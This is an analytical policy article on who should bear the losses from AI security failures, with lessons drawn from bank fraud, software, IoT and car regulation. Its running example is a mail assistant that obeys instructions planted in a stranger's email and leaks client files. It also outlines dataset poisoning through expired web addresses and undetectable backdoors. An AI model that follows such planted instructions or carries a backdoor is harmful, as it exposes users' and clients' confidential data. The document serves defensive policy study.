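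Neither test depends on who behaved worst. The stranger could have prevented the leak at no cost by not sending the email, but the law will probably never reach him. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore applies Calabresi's idea to online fraud and argues that the party best placed to counter a risk should bear it, even if a customer's poor decision let the criminal in.

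If the law makes the wrong party responsible, the firm's clients cannot correct the mistake by paying the integrator to restrict the assistant, because they have never heard of the integrator.

### What each party can do about the mail assistant

The developer can train its model to resist planted instructions, which benefits every product built on the model. But the developer does not know which of the accounting firm's folders are confidential or which addresses belong to clients. The integrator knows what its product is for and can stop the assistant from sending files while the assistant is reading outside mail.

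Moore suggests asking how much a company can know about an attack and how far the attack depends on its service. A money transfer business may have no idea what a payment is for. PayPal is better placed to prevent harm when a fraudster opens an account and uses it to send victims payment requests. The integrator resembles PayPal because its product fetches the hostile message, opens the files and sends them out.

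The accounting firm can decide which folders to open to the assistant and whether to require approval for outgoing messages. In *Thought for the week* (2026), Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and cyber risk, passes on a longer checklist for firms that use AI agents. They should know which agents they run, what each can access and do without approval, whether anyone monitors it, and whether they can cut off its access immediately. He doubts that people could interrupt an attack by a fast-moving agent, so he recommends automatic monitoring and shutdown. A bank could build that, but a small accounting firm would have to buy it, most likely from the integrator.

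The bookkeeper can check what the assistant sends if it shows her first, but she could hardly have prevented the original attack, and the clients could do nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that leaks from one mail assistant cost $10 million a year across all its customers, and that three precautions are available.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented if nobody else acts | Net gain |
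|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the model to resist attacks | $3 million | 40% | $4 million | $1 million |
| Integrator limits the assistant's permissions | $1 million | 70% | $7 million | $6 million |
| Users check the assistant's actions | $8 million | 30% | $3 million | −$5 million |

The integrator should act first, because it prevents the most loss for the least money. After it limits permissions, $3 million of expected loss remains. If the developer's training prevents 40% of that, it saves $1.2 million but costs $3 million, so it is not worth doing for this product. Without those limits, the same training would pass Hand's test. A judge who looked only at the developer could therefore find it negligent for omitting training that would have been wasteful if the integrator had limited permissions.

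The answer changes if the developer supplies the same model to 100 such products. Even if every integrator limits permissions, $300 million of expected loss remains. The developer trains the model once, so it still pays $3 million, but the training now prevents $120 million of that loss. Training would be worth its cost with as few as three products. The cost of user checking rises with the number of products, because each has its own users. Across the 100 products, it would cost $800 million and prevent at most $90 million of the remaining loss.

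Training might work less well than this, since many of the attacks it stops could be ones that the limits already make harmless. Adaptive attackers also beat all three training defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. But with $300 million at stake, training pays for itself if it prevents 1% of the remaining loss.

After both companies have taken precautions, the 100 products still cause $180 million of expected loss a year. If no other precaution is worth its cost, a negligence rule leaves that loss with the victims. Strict liability would move it to the companies, which could spread it among their customers through higher prices and would have a reason to look for better precautions.

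If only integrators are liable, it is less obvious how to get the developer to spend $3 million on the training. The training saves each integrator $1.2 million, so no single integrator would pay for it, but the developer could recover the cost by charging each of the 100 integrators an extra $30,000. That works if integrators can tell that the model is safer, but developers' published test results are often not comparable.

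Making both companies liable is one way to solve this problem. If they split every loss equally, the integrator in the example spends $1 million to save itself $3.5 million, and the developer spends $3 million to save itself $60 million, so both act. An equal split fails when a precaution costs more than half the loss it prevents but less than all of it. If permission limits cost $4 million per product, they would still be worth having because they prevent $7 million of loss, but an integrator that bore half the loss would save only $3.5 million and would not pay for them.

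Kretschmer and colleagues would have developers and operators share liability for attacks on continuously updated systems, but not for attacks on systems that a developer trains once and does not update. In their example, a parking garage uses a camera to read number plates, and the operator would bear the loss if somebody drove in with a fake plate. That makes sense for a fake plate, since the camera may have read it correctly and more training would not help. The rule is harder to justify when a pattern makes the camera misread a real plate, because the same pattern might work at every garage that uses the model, and the developer could fix the problem once for all of them.

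### Open models, disabled safeguards and poisoned data

The integrator in the example could rely on a developer that was still available to train the model. Some developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, then disappear or lose interest. Such an open-weight model may come from a university group that earns nothing from it. The developer can train the model to resist attacks before publishing it, so that every downloaded copy starts with that protection. But it cannot update the copies after publication, and anyone can remove the protection by training the model further.

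That leaves the integrator, which chose the model and can still limit its permissions or switch to a different one. Kretschmer and colleagues would place responsibility first on the company that adapts an open model for a particular purpose, and the EU's Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. An integrator that expects to be liable for a model's weaknesses also has a reason to look for models with good security records. Under this rule, developers would probably still do too little security training before publishing a model, but making them liable for a free model might persuade them not to publish it.

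A deployer that switches off a safeguard seems to be the party that could have prevented the harm at least cost, because leaving the safeguard on costs it very little. If 10,000 firms use the mail assistant in the example, the expected loss is $1,000 a year for each firm, and permission limits reduce it to $300. A firm that disables the limits adds $700 a year of expected loss, most of which falls on its clients. It should have left them on unless they cost it more than $700 a year in lost time.

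But the integrator may have designed a safeguard that it knew people would disable. If the assistant demands approval 30 times a day, many firms will turn approvals off, and the integrator will see this in its records. It could have designed the assistant to ask only when sending a file to a new address. In that case, a better design would have been the cheapest precaution, even though the firm turned approvals off. Either way, the client had no say in the setting, so it makes sense to let her claim from either company and have the two companies divide the damages between them.

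Poisoned public data is the hardest of these cases because the loss begins with people who have no connection to the product. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied large image datasets that consisted of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the pictures that later users of the dataset would download. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two popular datasets.

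Whoever compiles such a dataset can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets developers discard files that have changed. This check is cheap, although it also discards pictures that someone has harmlessly resized. But a volunteer who compiles a free dataset could not pay for the losses of a large software company's customers. The developer chose the data and can check the fingerprints, so it is the better party to hold liable.

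Fingerprints do not help if the attacker wrote the poisoned page before anyone collected it. No integrator could find the resulting backdoor by inspecting its own product, and the developer might not find it either. There may be no cheap way to avoid this loss. In that case, holding the developer liable would compensate victims and encourage research into detection, but it would prevent few attacks in the short run.

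### How contracts divide the loss

Contracts can shift losses away from the party that would otherwise be liable by law. Suppliers of AI services commonly sell them to businesses "as is", cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, and promise to defend customers mainly against copyright claims. If an integrator pays a model's developer $200,000 a year and a weakness in the model leads to leaks that cost the integrator $5 million, it could recover at most $200,000 under such a cap, even if it proved that the weakness caused the leaks.

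The integrator can use the same clause against its own customers. If the accounting firm pays $600 a year for the assistant, the cap limits its claim to $600. The cap does not bind the firm's clients, so they can sue the firm for the full loss. The contracts therefore shift the loss towards the small business that had the least control over the product, which is nearly the opposite of the result Calabresi's test would give. Kretschmer and colleagues propose a ban on passing responsibility down the chain, which would prevent some of this.

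Large customers can negotiate better terms, including an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's losses. Hengesbaugh expects the outcome of a case to depend partly on liability caps and indemnities and partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. He adds that AI regulation could give companies that comply a defence in court.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance could reinforce the incentives in the worked example. An insurer that covered the integrator could charge less if the assistant had narrow permissions, much as home insurers give discounts for good locks. But many insurers are considering excluding AI from their policies instead.

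A company's general liability policy mainly covers injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. ISO has written three optional exclusions for generative AI, with a January 2026 edition date. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the first removes cover for all three kinds of harm, the second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

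According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", the exclusions define generative AI as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition plainly covers the mail assistant. It is less clear whether it covers a model that only labels road signs, because an insurer could argue that a label is a response.

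These exclusions probably matter less to the accounting firm's client than to someone physically injured by an AI product, since stolen tax records cause mostly financial loss. The firm and the integrator would instead seek coverage under cyber insurance or errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says that both kinds of policy may cover privacy claims over biometric technology, and that cyber or property insurance may cover losses when an AI failure interrupts a business.

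Some exclusions apply to these policies too. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions insurance and two types of cover for company managers and trustees. The exclusion applies to claims over the use or development of AI and over a company's own AI policies and procedures. The accounting firm therefore could not avoid it by arguing that its real mistake was poor supervision.

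*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". An insurer could refuse to pay for a theft even if the thief guessed the bookkeeper's password and used the assistant only to find the right folder faster. The firm would argue that courts usually read exclusions narrowly, but it would have to pay for the lawsuit.

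It is unclear how widely insurers have adopted these clauses. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many were using them. He argued that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover businesses that use AI at all. Older policies that never mention AI may still provide "silent" cover, and some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it. The law firm Fenwick notes that cyber insurance went through a similar change.

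Under an exclusion, the integrator still has a reason to prevent leaks because it has to pay for them itself. That works only as long as it can pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can lose no more than that, whether a leak costs $1 million or $50 million, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger leak, and most of the victims would get nothing.

### Bank fraud in Britain and the United States

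Payment fraud offers some of the best evidence on whether making a different party bear a loss changes behaviour, because banks count their losses and the rules have changed on known dates. It is also an easier case than leaked records, because missing money shows up on a bank statement and banks can usually afford to pay.

In 2023 victims reported losing $628 million to online crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually bear the loss, such as card fraud. They reported losing $11.5 billion to crimes for which intermediaries usually do not, such as fake invoices and investment scams. Moore, who took the figures from reports to the FBI, attributes the gap to incentives. But he compares different crimes rather than the same crime before and after a rule change. People whose banks have refunded them also have less reason to report a loss to the FBI, so the $628 million figure may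 be too low.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compares how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them.

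The American rule invited false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, and the rule encouraged banks to invest in cameras and encryption. Because British banks turned complaints away, they had no central records they could use to spot patterns of fraud. Dishonest employees who stole cards often used machines near the victim's home, and the banks took the location as evidence that the customer had been careless.

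In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. Pressure from a lawsuit raised the official figure in stages to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was about 1 in 10,000. He was advising the customers who were suing, so he was not neutral, but the official revisions alone suggest that the banks had not looked very hard for errors. Moore adds that British banks had higher fraud losses per person, but the two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of the rule.

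The mail assistant could lead to similar disputes, because its records may make it look as if the bookkeeper sent the files herself. An integrator that bears no liability has little reason to investigate further. Anderson observed in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. An approval button can do both, since it stops some leaks and lets the integrator blame the user for the rest.

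### The American chip card rule of 2015

Chips make payment cards much harder to copy than magnetic stripes do, but they work only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. From October 2015 the American card networks made shops bear the loss from fraud if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could not read the chip. The bank remained liable if both had adopted chips or neither had. In effect, the networks charged the loss to the party that had failed to take the precaution.

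The rule got companies to adopt chips. According to the Kansas City Fed, the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The rule's effect on fraud was much less impressive. The table shows losses from counterfeit ordinary debit cards, in cents per $100 spent in person.

| Type of debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
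|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Networks that grew out of cash machines | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The 2023 figures come from Hayashi (2026), *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud cost only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

PaymentsJournal's *Counterfeit Fraud Down 76% Since America's Switch to Chip Cards* (2018) gives a much better result, but the 76% is Visa's figure for shops that had already installed chip terminals. It leaves out shops without them, where criminals could use their counterfeit cards instead.

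One explanation for the disappointing national figures is that the cards kept their magnetic stripes. A criminal could copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal would read the stripe instead. The liability rule also didn't make banks require a PIN. Losses from lost and stolen cards on the Visa-type networks rose from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021. Companies installed chips because the rule rewarded it. Similarly, a law that made integrators liable only if they lacked a prompt injection filter would probably lead many to install one, whether or not it prevented attacks.

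Some fraud also moved online, where a chip does not help. In-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Online shopping was also growing, so the shift from in-person to remote fraud cannot explain the whole increase. Hayashi (2025) found in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that the rate of online fraud on debit cards rose only gradually after 2015, whereas in many other countries it had jumped after the switch to chips. She suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy.

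The shift also changed who paid for fraud. By 2021, shops were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud on Visa-type debit cards, while banks were losing 4.3 cents. Cardholders' losses also rose, to 2.5 cents, although no rule had changed for them. Hayashi found that cardholders' losses had risen again by 2023, and nobody has established why.

### Britain's reimbursement rule of 2024

British banks must now refund many customers whom criminals trick into sending money. This kind of fraud resembles prompt injection more than card fraud does, because someone with permission makes the payment. Since October 2024, the victim's bank and the bank that receives the money have split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks can refuse if the customer was not careful enough, and can make the victim bear the first £100.

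The rule most affected receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing before, even though criminals used accounts there to collect the money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses to these scams fell by about 21% compared with 2023, or £73 million a year. Banks reimbursed 65% of losses, up from 54%. The regulator that wrote the rule commissioned the evaluation.

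The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences in how much banks improved. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Better incentives would produce this pattern, but banks with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Several firms also said in interviews that the rule had made them act or bring their plans forward.

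Some of the fraud appears to have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Customers' losses to scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Prevention and administration cost the banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, so on the simplest calculation the policy had a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams and prevented a further £18 million of losses that victims have not yet reported, Frontier Economics calculates that the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. It still thinks the policy was worthwhile because fraud would probably have grown without it.

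The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that customers had become significantly less cautious, although critics had warned that expecting refunds would make them careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value on the grounds that the customer had not been careful enough. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

Banks applied the standard of care very differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims on this ground, while others never used it. A law that excused integrators whenever a customer had been careless with the settings could produce the same inconsistency.

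The evaluation is also relevant to the argument for making flaws visible first. From October 2023 the regulator published figures on fraud and refunds at the largest banking groups. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication alone led them to prevent more fraud or that customers switched banks.

Many people in the industry told Frontier Economics that the rule puts all the pressure on banks, although 30% of these losses begin on online platforms and another 31% with calls or texts. The Payment Systems Regulator has also called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms companies. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, but a platform can protect thousands of people by removing a fraudulent advertisement before they see it. Similarly, a developer can train one model that is used in 100 products.

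## What security rules for software and connected devices achieved

Britain's reimbursement rule made banks pay for fraud losses that their customers had often borne. Software companies have rarely faced such a rule, and for decades they have sold their products under licences that disclaim liability. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, policymakers accepted this to help a young industry grow. Opponents of new AI rules make a similar argument today.

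### Decades without liability

Ross Anderson, who had studied the British cash machine disputes, used economics to explain insecure software in his 2001 essay *Why Information Security Is Hard*. Part of the cost of an insecure computer falls on people other than its owner. A home user might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect her own files, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop criminals from using her computer to attack Amazon.

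Software companies also had good reasons to release products quickly. People want the operating system that everybody else uses, so the company that attracts customers first often keeps the market. A company that spent an extra year removing flaws could lose to a competitor that sold a flawed product and repaired it later. *Smart policies for smart products*, an OECD paper, reports that "build first, patch later" is still common among makers of connected devices.

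Buyers could not correct this because they could not tell which products were secure. Anderson compared software to the used cars in an argument by the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $1,500, the average value. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Like those owners, a software company that spends more on security can't get a price that reflects it.

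In November 1988 the Morris worm disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. One flaw it exploited was a memory error, in which a program accepts more text than it has room for and the excess lets an attacker run their own commands. Programmers have long known how to avoid such errors, but Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, cites a Google estimate that they account for 75% of the flaws used in zero-day exploits, which are attacks that begin before a patch exists. He also points out that 15 weaknesses appeared on every one of MITRE's yearly lists of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from 2019 to 2023. Two of the top three in 2024 were SQL injection and a similar attack on web pages, both of which programmers can eliminate with readily available techniques.

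The licences did not necessarily cause this poor record. Companies have hundreds of millions of lines of old code in languages that allow memory errors, and engineers at Google and Apple have concluded that rewriting it all is impractical. Some companies also improved security without being liable. In January 2002, after a series of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. Nobody knows how much liability would have improved security or reduced the amount of software produced.

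### The US attempt to shift liability

Scholars had debated software liability for decades, but politicians mostly avoided it. *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (Dempsey, 2023) describes it as a subject that nobody dares touch. In March 2023, more than 34 years after the Morris worm, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shifting liability onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposed legislation would have restricted liability disclaimers and created a safe harbour for companies that met certain standards.

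The administration never settled on a standard. In March 2024 it invited law professors and think tank experts to discuss the problem, according to the White House's *ONCD Aims to Incentivize Secure Coding Practices to Protect All Software Users* (2024). Near the end of its term, National Cyber Director Harry Coker called liability a "tough, tough challenge" and said his office had a range of detailed options ready for its successors, according to Federal News Network's *WH national cyber director finalizing software liability proposals*. After nearly two years, the administration had not produced a law. In February 2025 Dempsey wrote that one would normally assume the proposal was dead.

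The government made more progress as a customer. From 2024, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. Dempsey considers these requirements weak. For example, companies had to encrypt sensitive data only "to the extent practicable". The attestations also covered how a company worked, not whether its products contained well-known flaws. In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to submit evidence as well. President Trump dropped that requirement in June, and in January 2026 his budget office let each agency decide whether to ask for attestations.

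Congress is now considering conflicting proposals on technology companies' liability. Senators Hawley and Murphy want to make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone, as Graham reported. But a Senate bill on telecommunications security would limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them, according to *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, a November 2026 article by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the bill.

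### Breach notification laws

Breach notification laws require a company to inform people when somebody steals their data, but do not specify how the company must protect it. California passed the first such law in 2002, after hackers broke into a state payroll database with records on about 265,000 employees. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told Californians that it had sold their details to criminals, and told people elsewhere only under pressure. Other states then copied California's law, and by 2018 every state had one.

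In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier explains the economic argument for these laws. A company that must announce a breach bears more of its cost, so it has a reason to spend more on preventing the next one. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) identifies lost customers and lawsuits as two ways the company could bear that cost. The notice may also help victims protect themselves, for instance by blocking new credit in their name.

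Data breach disclosure laws are easier to evaluate than most security rules because states adopted them at different times. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares changes in identity theft complaints to the FTC between states that had adopted a law and states that had not. Suppose complaints rise by 10% in states without a law and by 4% in states that have just adopted one. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law reduced the increase by about six percentage points.

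"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" used data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that laws requiring disclosure of data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. Identity theft cost companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, and breaches caused up to 35% of the cases whose origin was known. If breaches accounted for the same share of the losses, a 6.1% reduction would be worth up to about $1.2 billion a year.

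However, an earlier version of the same study, with data up to 2007, estimated a reduction of only about 2%, according to Schneier. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the draft's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant, even after accounting for differences in income, urbanisation and the strictness of the laws. The estimate tripled between drafts, so it is not very solid. The complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a notice may prompt people to discover and report a theft, which would make the law look less effective than it is.

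Later research has not settled whether data breach notification laws work. Aniket Kesari compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match its trend before adoption. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, he distinguishes laws by whether companies must also notify regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. He argues that the laws work in some circumstances and not in others, so an average for all states may hide important differences. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* still describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled".

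### California's ban on shared default passwords

Makers of cameras, routers and other connected devices used to ship thousands of units with the same username and password, such as "admin" for both. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to search the internet for such devices and try about 60 common combinations. Mirai gained control of a few hundred thousand devices. That October, attackers used them to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic, and cut many people off from Netflix, PayPal and Twitter, as JD Supra recounts.

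California responded with the first state law on the security of connected devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *California Governor Signs into Law Bill* (2018). The governor signed it in September 2018, and it took effect in January 2020, just over three years after the attack on Dyn. The law, as quoted by the law firm Cooley, requires "a reasonable security feature or features" appropriate to the device and the information it handles. A device that people can log into from outside their local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own password or makes the owner choose a new one before first use.

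The general standard can adapt to new technology, but Security Magazine's *California’s 'Other' Game-Changer* warns that, except on passwords, it gives manufacturers little assurance that their security will satisfy a regulator. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) notes that the password rule is fairly easy for manufacturers to implement, manageable for owners, and adequate against attacks like Mirai's.

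Only government lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can enforce the law. No enforcement case appears to have become public in almost seven years, and nobody seems to have measured whether the law reduced attacks. A manufacturer would probably not make a less secure version for other states, so any benefit has likely spread well beyond California. This also makes it hard to find a comparison group.

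### Britain's product security regime

Britain first tried a voluntary approach, publishing a code of practice with 13 guidelines for connected consumer devices in 2018. Copper Horse, a security company, has since checked every year how many manufacturers give researchers a public way to report flaws. The share rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022, according to *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026). The government decided that this was too slow, arguing in its *Government response to the call for views* that the market was growing faster than good practice was spreading.

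The binding rules took effect on 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn, and made three of the code's recommendations legal duties. Just before the rules began, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of manufacturers and a separate check of public information about 70 companies. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) reports the results.

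| Duty | Manufacturers that said all their products complied | Check of 70 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords that are unique to each product or chosen by the user | 52% | 32 complied at least partly |
| A public contact for reporting flaws, with response times | 58% | 24 showed evidence of compliance |
| A published minimum period for security updates | 27% | No clear information for 34 |

Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers identified took part in the survey, and some were reluctant because they feared revealing that they did not comply. The true compliance rates may therefore have been lower. Participants generally found the duties straightforward, except for the one on updates, which requires a manufacturer only to state an update period, however short. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with up to £20,000 a day for a continuing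 breach.

A more alarming figure comes from SafeShark, a testing company that found 92 of 124 products failed to meet the requirements (Digital TV News, *SafeShark finds connected devices not compliant with UK security law*). But Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reported the findings only three days after the rules began, so the figure reflects compliance around that time and can't show how manufacturers responded to the law over time. SafeShark also has an interest in persuading companies that they need testing.

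Some manufacturers do seem to have responded. Panesar and colleagues use a test based on the British rules. A manufacturer passes if it has a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and says when it will reply. The pass rate more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the British law by name. However, their survey covers manufacturers worldwide, including some that may not sell in Britain.

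The researchers also checked the makers of popular devices at large retailers. The table shows what share of them had a reporting policy.

| Location of retailers | 2024 | 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73.3% | 86.4% | +13.1 |
| European Union | 61.4% | 77.3% | +15.9 |
| United States | 45.3% | 77.8% | +32.5 |

British retailers did best in both years, but the other two groups improved more. The British law may have helped them too, because a company usually publishes one policy for all its customers. American retailers also started from a lower level, and the researchers changed their method in 2025, checking at most 15 manufacturers per retailer. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement the British law caused.

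The rules also apply to retailers, and established shops seem better able to comply than online marketplaces. Every manufacturer in the samples from Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with 60% at Amazon UK. Only 16 of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added to their survey in 2025 had one. They also found an unbranded vehicle tracker on Walmart's American website, so a researcher who discovered a flaw in it would not know whom to tell.

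Having a policy is also weak evidence that a product is secure. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Of the 48 manufacturers of business devices that Copper Horse follows, 44 had a policy, although the consumer rules do not cover their business products. Perhaps large customers ask for one. But when the security firm NCC Group tested some common business devices for the government, it found a wide range of serious vulnerabilities, according to the UK government's *Call for views on enterprise connected device security* (2025). Ministers have so far asked manufacturers of these products to follow existing security principles voluntarily, according to SCL's *This week’s Tech-law round-up* (2026).

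Enforcement has been light. In the year to March 2026 the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 reporting policies. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes this as "building evidence for future enforcement" and does not give the number of products that failed. None of the enforcement actions OPSS published for October 2025 to March 2026 were under the connected device rules.

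The government also has not published a measured effect on attacks. In August 2026 officials were still collecting businesses' views for an interim review, according to the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group. Default passwords seem to have become rare. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study in which 4.7% of 170 devices with available documentation came with a default password. Its own examination of six devices found no shared default password. But many manufacturers now make customers create an account in a phone app, which they might have done without any law. Older devices will also stay in people's homes for years.

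The security company Kaspersky, cited by DSIT, found that criminals mainly infect connected devices by guessing weak passwords or exploiting flaws in network software. The three British duties directly address only the passwords. In 2025 the operators of Aisuru, another network of hijacked routers and cameras, took over devices partly through software flaws and launched attacks many times larger than the one on Dyn.

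### Applying these lessons to machine learning

Default passwords are unusually easy to ban because the manufacturer knows how to remove them, the repair costs little and does not make the product worse, and an inspector can check the result in minutes. None of these conditions holds for a language model's tendency to follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

Dempsey offers a useful liability test for software that the government buys. A supplier would be liable if its product had a common weakness that an available technique could have eliminated. An integrator would therefore be liable if the customer database its assistant used were vulnerable to SQL injection, but not merely because the model was vulnerable to prompt injection.

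Old code with memory errors is a closer comparison to machine learning systems than passwords are, because companies cannot replace all of that code and have to live with some of the flaws. Dempsey describes research on sandboxing, which restricts what each part of a program can do so that an attacker who exploits one part cannot reach the rest. Limits on the mail assistant's tools work similarly.

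Some settings in AI products resemble default passwords. An integrator might sell the assistant with access to every client folder and permission to send files to new addresses. A law could require both settings to be off by default, and an inspector could easily check this. But the accounting firm bought the assistant to find and send files, so it may turn both settings on right away. Camera owners had no such reason to restore a default password, so the rule would probably achieve less for assistants than it did for cameras.

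A rule for AI could at least take effect faster than one for devices, because an integrator that runs its assistant on its own servers can change the settings for every customer overnight, while a camera with a bad password may stay in use for ten years. Britain's duties on reporting flaws and stating an update period also transfer well to AI, as does breach notification, because a company can meet these requirements without knowing how to repair anything. If the accounting firm would have to notify its clients after a leak, it has a reason to give the assistant access to fewer folders, though the estimates for identity theft suggest that the effect would be modest.

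Britain's code for connected devices became a European Standard in June 2020, and binding rules took effect almost four years later. Its voluntary code for AI security became a European Standard in January 2026. At the same pace, Britain would have binding rules for AI security in late 2029.

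## What security rules for cars and medical devices achieved

Someone who hijacks a car or a pacemaker can injure the person using it, whereas criminals who hijack a home camera mostly harm strangers. Cars and medical devices had powerful regulators long before anyone could hack them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make a manufacturer recall unsafe cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. European authorities approve each type of car before sale. These regulators have had to adapt rules written for faulty products to cover deliberate attacks.

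### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep through its entertainment system. From that system they could interfere with the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. CERT/CC noted that some of these entertainment systems appeared to accept connections over Sprint's mobile phone network.

According to NHTSA (2015), Fiat Chrysler (FCA) filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on 23 July, three days after the agency received a report by the experts. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a newspaper report that the company acted under government pressure. Sprint blocked the open port on its network, which protected cars before their owners had done anything.

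Updating the cars themselves took longer. FCA reported in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) that it had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by late October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017.

There is no sign that criminals ever used the flaw. NHTSA investigated 30 complaints and field reports of suspected hacking and confirmed none. Owners or the company submitted 26 of the 30 after a magazine described the researchers' attack, according to the agency's summary in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*.

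FCA issued the recall three days after the experts' report, but according to its own filing, it had discovered the open port in January 2014, about 18 months earlier. A recall power works quickly once the regulator knows about a flaw, but the manufacturer often knows first.

The United States still relies on recalls, rather than a binding standard, to regulate vehicle cybersecurity. NHTSA published voluntary advice in 2016 and updated it in 2022. By law, its safety standards must be "stated in objective terms", and it would be difficult to write an objective test for whether a car can resist hackers. A recall needs no such test, because it can cover any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The Jeep recall also helped owners far more than their private lawsuits, which failed.

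### Approval under UN Regulation 155

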